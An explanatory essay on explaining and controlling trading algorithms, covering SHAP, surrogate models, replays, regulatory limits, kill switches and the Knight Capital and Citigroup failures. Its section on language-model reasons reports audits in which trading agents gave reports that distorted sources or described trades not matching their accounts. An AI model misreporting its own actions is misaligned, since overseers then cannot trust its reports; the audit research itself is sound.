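In *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026) applied SHAP to models that forecast how the prices of five cryptocurrencies, from Bitcoin to much smaller coins, would change over the next three seconds. The models were gradient-boosted trees trained on second-by-second order book and trade data from January 2022 to October 2025.

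Order imbalance, the spread, and the gap between recent trade prices and the midpoint were the most influential groups of inputs in all five markets. Their effects also had similar shapes. A larger surplus of bids raised the forecast, but each further increase mattered less, and a wide spread weakened the signal. The agreement between models trained on different coins makes it less likely that the ranking was an accident of training. However, the correlations between inputs were also similar across the coins, so the result supports the importance of the groups more than the exact order of inputs within them.

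Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk then used the forecasts in two simulated trading strategies. The "taker" traded immediately at the best available price, while the "maker" posted limit orders and waited. On 10 October 2025, an announcement of US tariffs on Chinese goods set off a crash in which exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours. The taker bet on a fall, held the position for about 20 seconds instead of its usual one or two, and made a large profit. The maker kept buying as the price fell and lost heavily.

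Both strategies used the same forecasts, so one SHAP chart would describe both equally well. Their results differed because of rules outside the model. The maker kept a constant spread and had no rule to widen it or stop buying when the forecasts became extreme. A compliance officer who understood the forecasts but not those rules would have missed the main danger.

The chart would still have helped staff anticipate another risk, that false orders like Sarao's could distort the forecasts, which relied heavily on order imbalance. During the crash, one large bid briefly turned the forecast upwards, and the taker acted on it at once.

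The simulations had no delays in sending orders, and Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk acknowledge that live trading might not earn the same profits. The taker did significantly better than holding the coin in three of the five markets, but the maker did not do so in any of them.

### Copying the algorithm with a simpler one

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that a researcher trains to imitate a complicated one. It shows roughly what rule the algorithm is following, which SHAP does not.

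Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to trade from an order book. A standard feature-importance chart rated most of the agent's inputs as important, which explained very little. Their surrogate model reduced the agent to a single rule: buy if the quantity at the best bid is larger than the quantity at the best ask, and sell if it is smaller.

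They made the surrogate concentrate on the decisions that mattered most for profit. Let Q(s, a) be the reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) the reward it can expect from its usual behaviour there. The difference,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

is the advantage of that action. If buying and selling have nearly the same advantage, it hardly matters which one the surrogate picks. Before a large price move, a wrong choice is expensive, so the training pushes the surrogate harder to get it right.

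The rule earned profits fairly close to the agent's, but that does not prove the agent used it. The agent may have relied on another input that moves with the two quantities. The simulation also ignored trading costs, and an agent that had to pay them would probably trade less often and follow a different rule.

A surrogate can also fail when small errors lead it into situations the original never encountered, such as holding a larger position. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a training method that collects situations from runs of both the original and the surrogate, and trains the surrogate on what the original would do in them.

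In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) tested surrogates in changing markets. His reinforcement-learning agents owned an option that gains when the S&P 500 rises, and sold some of the index to offset the risk. They usually sold slightly less than the amount the standard Black-Scholes formula gives, because a fall in the index often comes with higher expected volatility, which supports the option's price.

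Zernikov had a program search for short formulas that reproduced the agents' choices. In 2017, the formula was to take the number of index units to sell per option under Black-Scholes and add m − 1.045, where m is the index's forward price (its price for delivery when the option expires) divided by the option's strike. When the forward price equals the strike, this lowers the amount by 0.045, for example from 0.53 units to 0.485. A compliance officer could understand and check this formula.

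The correlation between the formulas' choices and the agents' averaged 0.995 across the nine test years, but the formulas also failed when the agents did. In 2022, the index fell almost 20% and volatility did little to support option prices. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agent's sales of the index recovered only about 92% of the average loss on the option, while selling the Black-Scholes amount recovered about 101%. The short formula performed significantly worse than the agent that year, even though its average copying error was smaller than in any other test year. A close average fit is therefore weak evidence of how a surrogate will perform on the days that matter most.

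### Replaying a decision with one input changed

A firm can also rerun a past decision with one input changed to see whether the algorithm does the same thing. This tests whether the input affected that decision, which is often what an investigator wants to know.

In the two-input example, setting only the imbalance to a typical value lowers the forecast by 8, from 10 to 2, although the imbalance's Shapley value is 6. Setting only the trend to a typical value lowers the forecast by 6. The two changes add up to 14, more than the whole forecast, because part of the effect requires both inputs and is therefore counted in both changes. A firm that reports only one of these numbers could easily exaggerate or understate an input's role.

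Correlated inputs are a problem here too. If an analyst removes most of the bids but leaves the spread and volatility as they were, the algorithm faces an order book that would rarely occur, and its reaction may have no bearing on how it behaves in real trading. The replay also leaves the rest of the market unchanged, so it can show that an algorithm would have sold 1,000 fewer contracts, but not how other traders would have responded.

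To reproduce a decision, the firm must also use the version of the algorithm that was running at the time. Firms must time-stamp, approve and record material changes, but a firm that saves only the versions with those changes may be unable to reproduce a decision made after a series of minor updates. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component.

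*LiveTradeBench* (2025) replays the trades of language-model agents several days late. The delay systematically reduced their returns, which is evidence that the agents were using current market information and not trading at random. The test doesn't show which information they used.

### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can generate an explanation for its decision to buy a share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision, but a plausible reason may have had no influence on it. If a price rises and good news appears at the same time, the model may cite the news even though it would have bought on the price alone. To check whether the news mattered, staff could replay the decision several times without it, since the model may answer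 differently each time.

An AI agent's written reasons carry information about its trading. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents' stated plans to buy or sell strongly predicted their price forecasts and orders. The paper concludes that reasoning drives beliefs, but its regressions show only that the plans, forecasts and orders are correlated, and a recent price rise could have caused all three.

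Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested cause and effect more directly, though in simple grid worlds rather than markets. When they transplanted the start of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, its action followed the transplanted reasoning, so the text did influence the action. But changes in the agent's beliefs along the way did not consistently explain changes in the action it preferred.

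*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) audited language models in a simulated market. Each of 13 models received 1 million yuan to trade ten Chinese shares and made three decisions a day from March to June 2026. The audit compared each model's reports with its orders, its account and the news available at the time. Of the 1,070 decision points with audited trades, 73% had at least one gap, such as a distorted source, an important fact the model had ignored, or an unverifiable claim.

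Most gaps concerned evidence, but some were more basic. At a quarter of its trading points, the model Qwen3 235B described trades that did not match the changes in its account. High returns did not guarantee good reports. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, but had gaps at 68% of its trading points.

An incomplete report can still give the true reason for a trade, so the 73% does not measure how often the reasons were false. The audit can also miss false reasons, because it can catch a false statement about a company but not a true statement that played no part in the decision. In *AlphaQuanter* (2025), human raters checked whether a trading agent's claims were supported by the data it had looked up, and that check has the same limitation.

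An agent can faithfully report a bad reason for its decision. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that went ahead with a deal because the other side falsely claimed there was a shortage. The agent reported this reason honestly, so its explanation would have passed a check for faithfulness alone. *Loyal Agents* also found that training made agents' reasons more faithful, partly because the agents learned to leave out claims they could not support. A firm that rewards its agents for well-supported explanations may therefore get shorter explanations.

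Researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on its explanations. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal numbers into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers label these features with concepts, then strengthen or weaken a concept to see how the output changes. They applied this to risk aversion and to excessive optimism in forecasts based on news. The method may reveal influences that are missing from the model's explanations, but it requires access to the model's internals. Okcu and colleagues also had only limited success in controlling their agents' actions through internal edits.

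### Inferring a strategy from trade records

Investigators outside the firm begin by putting events in order. Suppose one broker records a sale, and another records a cancelled bid 60 milliseconds later. If each clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, the cancellation may have come first, and could have been a cause of the sale rather than a reaction to it. EU rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, which makes such reversals much less likely.

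Next, investigators need to know which orders belong to the same trader. A firm may use several brokers and accounts, and on a public data feed its orders look like those of unrelated traders. Account identifiers let investigators combine the firm's orders and calculate its total position.

They can then group accounts by behaviour, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the 2010 crash. In this invented example, three accounts trade the same futures contract on the same day.

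| Account | Contracts traded | Largest net position | Net position at the close | Trades from its own waiting orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 900 | 10 | 80% |
| B | 40,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 25% |
| C | 8,000 | −8,000 | −8,000 | 50% |

Account A looks like a market maker because it mostly waits for others to trade and keeps its position small. B also keeps its position small but usually takes other traders' offers, so it may be betting on very short-term price moves. C looks like an investor selling through an execution algorithm. But if C's owner bought the underlying shares at the same time, the owner was an arbitrageur, and the futures records alone would not show this.

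A more ambitious approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer searches for a goal that would make the observed actions the best choices. Okcu and colleagues used it to estimate how their agents valued different actions. But many goals can fit the same actions. Someone who saw only the index sales of Zernikov's agents might conclude that they were betting on a fall, when in fact they were hedging an option.

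ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, and says it must result in observable behaviour. Investigators can look for that behaviour, but it may not reveal how much two strategies have in common. In the cryptocurrency crash, for example, the taker and the maker used the same forecasts but traded in opposite directions.

### Five months and five years

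US regulators took almost five months to publish their final reconstruction of the crash of 6 May 2010. They had no single record of share orders across all exchanges and brokers, so staff had to collect data from many places and match it up.

Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, although he had traded on one futures exchange, which had a complete record of his orders. According to the US criminal complaint, the exchange had already contacted him about his orders in the spring of 2010. The main difficulty was showing that he never meant to fill the orders he cancelled, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. The complaint relied partly on emails in which he asked for changes to his trading software, which helped to explain the pattern of his orders. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

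The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail less than three weeks after the crash and adopted the rule in 2012, but large brokers only began reporting to it in June 2020. The trail tracks each order in US shares and listed options from the broker to its cancellation or execution, and links the order to a customer identifier. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, but most brokers' clocks are allowed to be off by up to 50 milliseconds.

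The system was operating in 2025, but its privacy and cost were in dispute. In February, the SEC exempted brokers from reporting many individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators should still be able to link a customer's orders through coded identifiers, but they may have to ask a broker who the customer is. In July, a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's order on how to divide the system's costs between exchanges and brokers.

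A more serious limit is that the audit trail leaves out futures. It would have made the 2010 collapse in individual shares much easier to reconstruct, but it would not have included the mutual fund company's sale or Sarao's orders.

### The dispute over Jane Street

Much can remain in dispute even when an authority knows who traded what, as in India's case against the US trading firm Jane Street. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred the firm from the country's markets and ordered it to hand over about 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI alleged that the firm had traded bank shares and futures to influence an index while holding much larger positions in options on that index.

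Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trading as arbitrage between options and shares whose prices had moved apart. It deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September, the firm appealed to a tribunal, complaining that SEBI had withheld documents. Jane Street said some of these came from earlier reviews that had found no manipulation. SEBI's order was interim, not a final finding of guilt.

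An arbitrageur and a manipulator could both buy shares and hold options that gain when the index falls. Comparing the sizes of the positions can help tell them apart, since an arbitrageur's two sides should roughly offset each other. SEBI calculated that on one day the firm's options position was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures. This is a strong reason for suspicion but not proof, because a firm may have other reasons for holding the additional options. Trade records also can't show whether the firm wanted its purchases to move the index or merely accepted that they would. The code, the instructions to traders and the firm's own forecasts of its effect on prices would be better evidence of its intent.

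### Why explaining each algorithm is not enough

Suppose ten firms each use an algorithm that sells 100 contracts, once, if the waiting bids fall below 80% of the waiting offers. The order book holds bids for 1,000 contracts and offers for 1,000. An investor sells 250, leaving bids for 750, or 75% of the offers. If only one firm used the algorithm, its sale would leave bids for 650. Instead, the ten firms try to sell 1,000 contracts between them, and the bids run out.

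Every firm could give the same complete and accurate explanation, that its algorithm sold because bids had fallen below 80% of offers. SHAP would attribute each sale to the order imbalance, and a surrogate model would recover the rule exactly. Neither would reveal that the other nine firms' algorithms had helped to produce the imbalance, because both methods explain an algorithm's decisions only in terms of its inputs. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk warn that their strategy could create a feedback loop if many traders used it.

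Replaying one firm's decision would not expose the problem either. If that firm had not sold, the other nine would still have tried to sell 900 contracts into bids for 750, so each firm could truthfully report that the bids would have run out without it. To find the cause, someone would have to run the algorithms together in a simulated order book and remove several at a time. No firm has the others' code, and an authority that collected all ten algorithms would still need to model how the rest of the market would react.

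## Limits, alerts and kill switches inside trading firms

A trading firm can't inspect its rivals' algorithms, but it can put limits on its own. The EU's rules for doing so are in RTS 6, whose formal title is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, known as 15c3-5, requires brokers with access to a market to have risk controls and supervisory procedures, especially for credit and operational risk, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015). (The group consists of staff from financial supervisors in ten countries and the EU.)

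### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a client asks a broker to sell 60,000 shares that trade at €20, and the broker's execution algorithm splits this parent order into 120 child orders of 500 shares each. Each child order must pass a series of automatic pre-trade controls before it reaches the exchange. The limits in this table are invented.

| Control | What it limits | Limit | This order |
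|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance from the current price | 3% | 0.1% |
| Maximum value | Money in one order | €250,000 | €9,990 |
| Maximum volume | Shares in one order | 10,000 | 500 |
| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations per second | 100 | 2 |
| Repeated-execution throttle | Runs of the strategy before it must stop | 150 | 120 in all |

The price collar catches mistakes such as a limit price of €2 instead of €20. A collar that checks each order only against the last price can still miss a gradual fall. If an algorithm sells ten times, each time 1% below the last price, every order passes a 3% collar, but the share ends up almost 10% lower. RTS 6 therefore requires collars to apply over a period of time as well, for example by comparing each order with the price five minutes earlier. Any collar also depends on a working data feed, because a mispriced order can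 pass if it is compared with an out-of-date price.

Firms need limits on both the value and the volume of an order because share prices differ so much. An order for 10,000 shares is worth €200,000 at €20 a share but €20 million at €2,000. At one cent a share, an order for five million shares is worth only €50,000, so only the volume limit would catch it.

The throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. When the count reaches the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

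ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total, because each limit catches a different fault. If the trader types 600,000 shares instead of 60,000, every child order still looks normal, and only the limit on the parent order stops the sale. If the splitting fails and the algorithm sends all 60,000 shares at once, the limit on child orders stops it. If the algorithm fails to register its own trades and keeps selling, the limit on the running total stops it at 60,000 shares, whereas the throttle would stop it only after 150 orders, when it had sold 75,000.

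A firm must run these checks on every order, however small, and on market makers' quotes. It can't rely on the exchange's checks alone. If it thinks one of the five controls is irrelevant to a strategy, it has to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

### Who may change a limit

A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader that the order is near the limit, but the trader may send it anyway. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. In the example, the firm might set a soft block on parent orders above 50,000 shares and a hard block above 100,000. The client's order would trigger a warning, and the hard block would stop the mistyped one.

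ESMA's definition of a hard block excludes any block that the trading desk can lift. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving the risk management and compliance departments.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. Traders therefore cannot override a block themselves, and getting approval takes time. This seems a sensible compromise, since a client may have a legitimate order larger than anyone expected when the firm set the limit. The procedure protects the market only if the people who verify the order can refuse it without fearing for their jobs.

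A soft block is a warning that the trader can override, so it depends on the trader reading it. A trader at Citigroup overrode warnings before the Nordic flash crash of 2022. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading. It accepts that traders may set their own soft limits if the firm trains them to do so.

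Choosing the limits is harder than installing them. ESMA expects firms to base them on quantitative data and to count how often each one triggers. But if a hard block never triggers, traders may be making few mistakes or the limit may be too high to catch them, and a firm can't tell which from the count alone. It can find out by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test system.

ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure how their orders affect prices during the day and to update their limits accordingly. A fixed limit becomes too generous when the order book thins. But if many firms reduce their limits at the same time, they also reduce the size of the bids they can post.

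When a client sends orders through a firm's connection to the exchange, the firm must check them with its own controls, even if the client has some too. Only the firm may change those controls, because otherwise a client could raise the limits meant to protect the firm from that client's losses.

### The first five seconds

Pre-trade controls check for faults that someone has anticipated. To catch other faults, RTS 6 requires people to monitor trading whenever the firm is sending orders. If the firm trades in more than one market, both the trader and the independent risk function must monitor across markets. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, including when the firm's own orders trigger an exchange's circuit breaker. People must then respond "as soon as possible", but the rules set no fixed deadline.

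A faulty algorithm can do a lot of damage in five seconds. Suppose it sends 100 orders a second, the most its message limit allows, and each order sells €10,000 of shares, for a total of €1 million a second. If an alert arrives after five seconds and a person needs another minute to understand it and act, the algorithm will have sold €65 million of shares. A throttle that halted it after 150 orders would have stopped it in a second and a half, after €1.5 million of sales. Staff can deal with a fault nobody foresaw, but automatic limits have to keep the damage small until they do.

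Staff also need correct figures. If an algorithm fails to register its trades, the same error may enter the firm's position report, so staff see nothing unusual on their screens while the firm keeps selling. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time where those organisations provide the data that way. Firms must also be able to calculate their total exposure in real time and, for derivatives, set limits on the size of positions as well as orders.

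### Using the kill switch

Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. To cancel only the right ones, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. A firm that labels its orders this way can withdraw one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running, but if it can't tell which algorithm is at fault, it may have to cancel everything.

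A usable kill switch has to stop the program that sends orders and deal with the orders it has already placed. If the firm only cancels the orders, a program that is still running may replace them a moment later. In supervisory statement SS5/18, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) describes kill switches as controls that stop trading or shut out a user. But if the firm stops the program and leaves its orders in the order book, other traders can still accept them at prices that nobody is updating, so the PRA expects the firm to decide in advance what will happen to outstanding orders.

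The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, to test how fast they work, and to require a person to restart trading. The written procedure must name who may restart it. When a firm uses another company's algorithm, ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help.

### What is left after the orders are gone

A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. If the runaway algorithm sold €65 million of shares that the firm did not own, the firm still has to buy them back, and it loses money if the price rises first. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that a failure during the day could force a firm to carry far more risk overnight than it had intended.

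A kill switch can even increase a firm's risk. Suppose an arbitrage algorithm is buying €50 million of shares and selling €50 million of index futures, so that a fall in the market costs the firm little. Someone triggers the switch when the algorithm has bought all the shares but sold only €20 million of futures. The switch cancels all open orders, including the futures sales that would have completed the hedge. The firm is left with €30 million of unhedged shares, and a 3% fall would cost it €900,000. A trader now has to finish the hedge by hand, probably in the same conditions that made the firm stop the algorithm.

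A kill switch also affects other traders, who lose orders they could have traded against. If a market maker supplies half the bids in an order book, its kill switch removes half the depth, with the same effect as the pauses of 6 May 2010. Automatic kill switches might make this withdrawal faster, particularly if firms set them to trigger at similar price moves.

RTS 6 addresses these problems but does not solve them. Firms must have other ways to manage their orders and positions after a shutdown, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. In a calm market, a firm can do this by reducing its quotes gradually and trading out of its positions over an hour. When an algorithm is malfunctioning in a falling market, gradual withdrawal prolongs the faulty orders. The firm then has to choose between prolonging them and risking disorderly trading by stopping abruptly,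 and it will choose better if it has rehearsed. RTS 6 requires an annual test of these arrangements, and the PRA expects the kill-switch procedure to list the factors to consider when stopping and restarting.

### Owners and annual tests

Someone must have the authority to make that choice. In SS5/18, the PRA expects firms to give every algorithm a named owner who is accountable for its use and performance, and to assign ownership of the kill switches. A senior manager must be responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole. The firm also keeps a list of all its risk controls, which records the current setting of each, who may change it, and how far it can be changed without authorisation. The PRA applies these expectations to currency trading that RTS 6 doesn't cover.

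An algorithm's owner may be reluctant to stop it, because stopping costs money immediately and the harm from letting it run is uncertain. RTS 6 partly addresses this by requiring compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does.

Each firm must assess its own algorithms and controls once a year. The risk function writes a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes testing whether the firm's systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If those months were quiet, a crash could easily bring more activity than the test covered.

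This test shows only whether the computers have the capacity to keep up. A system can process 8 million messages perfectly even if every one is a sell order. A different part of RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm's behaviour before deployment, to check that it doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets.

### What inspectors found

The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises trading firms in the UK, compared RTS 6 with the practices of ten principal trading firms (those that trade with their own money). Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on internal servers, so an order that failed a check could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

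Most of the weaknesses were in human oversight. Some firms had not clearly defined or recorded who was responsible for the controls. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly and could do little to challenge the traders. At some firms, a few people handled a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The quality of testing also varied. Some firms updated their simulations quickly after each episode of market stress, while others tested a narrow range of scenarios. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's tests.

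The FCA based its judgement on the firms' documents, a data request and meetings. These are good evidence that the controls exist but weaker evidence that they would work in a crash. Ten firms are also too few to represent the industry, and the published findings don't mention kill switches. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had asked two of the firms for attestations (formal assurances that they would meet the requirements) and had sent no further data requests since the review.

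The 2024 review by ESMA and the national supervisors similarly found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but set and governed them in very different ways, not always robustly. ESMA's briefing gives no figures for how many firms fell short.

*FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after failures led to unnoticed monitoring gaps and unintended positions. A firm may receive no alerts because its monitoring has a gap.

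### How small changes add up

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm again after a substantial change, so a firm has to decide which changes are substantial. For example, a firm might retrain a machine-learning model every week and retest it only after a change of more than 10%. If the model's typical order grows by 2% each week, no weekly change triggers a retest, but after 26 weeks the typical order is 67% larger than when the firm tested the model. If the firm had compared each new version with the last version it tested, rather than with the previous week's, it would have had to retest in week five.

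Retraining can push a model in the same direction for months. In a long calm period, each week of calm data replaces an older, more volatile week, and the model may come to rate ever larger orders as safe. If the changes were random in direction, they would largely cancel, and 26 of them would typically leave the model about 10% from where it started.

Order size is easy to measure, but changes in a model's behaviour can be harder to detect. Two versions of a model may trade almost identically on ordinary days and very differently when most bids disappear, so comparing them on data from an ordinary week would miss the difference. To detect it, a firm could run every version through the same simulated crashes and compare the results with those of the last approved version.

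The PRA tells firms not to break a significant change into smaller ones that each get a less rigorous test. The rule is aimed at people who want to avoid scrutiny, but automatic retraining can split a change in the same way without anyone intending it. At the firms the FCA reviewed, practice ranged from having no documented definition of a material change to requiring a senior manager to approve every change. Some firms also checked whether they had wrongly classed a material change as minor. If every change needs approval, a manager with fifty retrained models to approve each week may soon approve them without reading them.

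Pre-trade limits still apply to a model that has drifted. They cap the size and price of its orders, but they don't control whether it buys or sells, or whether it trades at the same time as everyone else.

### Passing every check in a falling market

The mutual fund company's sale on 6 May 2010 might well have passed most of these controls. The order was enormous but intentional. The algorithm could split it into child orders of ordinary size, each close to the current price, and the total never exceeded what the company had asked for. Staff looking for unexpected behaviour would have found little, because the algorithm was working as intended.

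A price collar measured over several minutes would have been more likely to interrupt the sale. The E-mini fell fast enough to trigger a collar of 2% over five minutes, but the interruption would have left the company with an incomplete hedge in a falling market. If firms had applied the same collar to purchases, it would also have blocked bids at the new, lower price just when they were needed. Checking the sale's effect on prices during the day, as ESMA recommends, could have slowed the sale more gently, although a firm can't easily separate the effect of its own orders from a fall that is happening anyway.

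Risk limits can cause sales. Suppose eight firms each own €30 million of the same share, and each has a rule to sell half, or €15 million, if the price falls 4%. If every €10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2%, one firm's sale lowers it by 0.3%, which looks harmless in that firm's tests. But together the eight firms sell €120 million and lower the price by 2.4%. In the multiplier, each firm's g is only 0.075, but their combined g is 0.6. Each sale is small enough to pass the pre-trade controls, and all the firms are following their risk policies.

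Better testing inside each firm would not reveal this, because a replay leaves out the other firms' reactions. The fault may also begin at another firm. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that an error at a fairly small firm could spread through the market because other firms' algorithms react to it. No firm can switch off the other seven. The Bank of England is exploring market-wide kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

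A bank that serves several trading firms can see a little more than any one of them. The PRA expects the bank's risk managers to deal with the danger that clients and other counterparties use similar strategies. If three of the eight firms were its clients, the bank could add up their holdings and prepare for €45 million of forced sales, but it would not know about the other €75 million.

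## Why human supervisors miss or override warnings

Staff at a trading firm decide whether to override a soft block, whether an alert matters, and when to use the kill switch. Regulators have reconstructed two cases in which staff made these decisions badly or too late, one at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 and the other at Citigroup's London trading business in 2022. In both cases, staff received automatic messages about the fault before the faulty orders reached the market.

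### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had written code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August. The code was part of SMARS, the program that split Knight's orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

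Knight stopped using the Power Peg function in 2003 but never deleted it. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep trading indefinitely if anything activated it.

In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. That server still held Power Peg, and the new orders carried the setting that would activate it.

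The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 on 1 August, when an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff in response to some customers' orders for early trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, it sent 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. To understand the error, a reader would also have had to know that Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

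Once the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders for 212 customer orders and kept sending them after the customer orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were filled, but SMARS didn't receive this information. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

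When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or generate alerts, so they had to know the limit to see that the account had exceeded it. The screen also fell behind in heavy trading, and its figures became inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

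Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If the $2 million limit had automatically blocked further orders, it would have stopped SMARS within about a second. Checking a running total against the parent orders, as ESMA now expects, would also have caught the fault.

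Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident and relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because the old code, which was at fault, became active on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess when a system fails just after an update, but staff could have prevented further damage by disconnecting SMARS before trying it.

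The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight holding about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in NYU's SEED database of enforcement cases.

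### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe events at Citigroup that began on a British public holiday. A client asked the bank to trade futures on a world share index, and a trader in London set out to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares.

A tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The order system had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

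The trader did check the size, but in a field that showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The list mixed 65 hard-block warnings with soft-block warnings. The soft block on baskets above $100 million should have produced the most useful warning, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

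The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. A second window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The design of the first window does not excuse this second mistake, because the figure was in plain view.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
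| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

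Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to notice what the controls let through. The team that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk normally watched clients' orders. In six seconds, its monitoring system received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all visibly linked to one trader. The desk answered clients' questions about the falling market, called other trading desks and checked news services for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from Citigroup.

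The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the order was cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed a position of minus $800 million instead of about plus $1.1 billion, and the negative figure was growing rapidly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the selling began.

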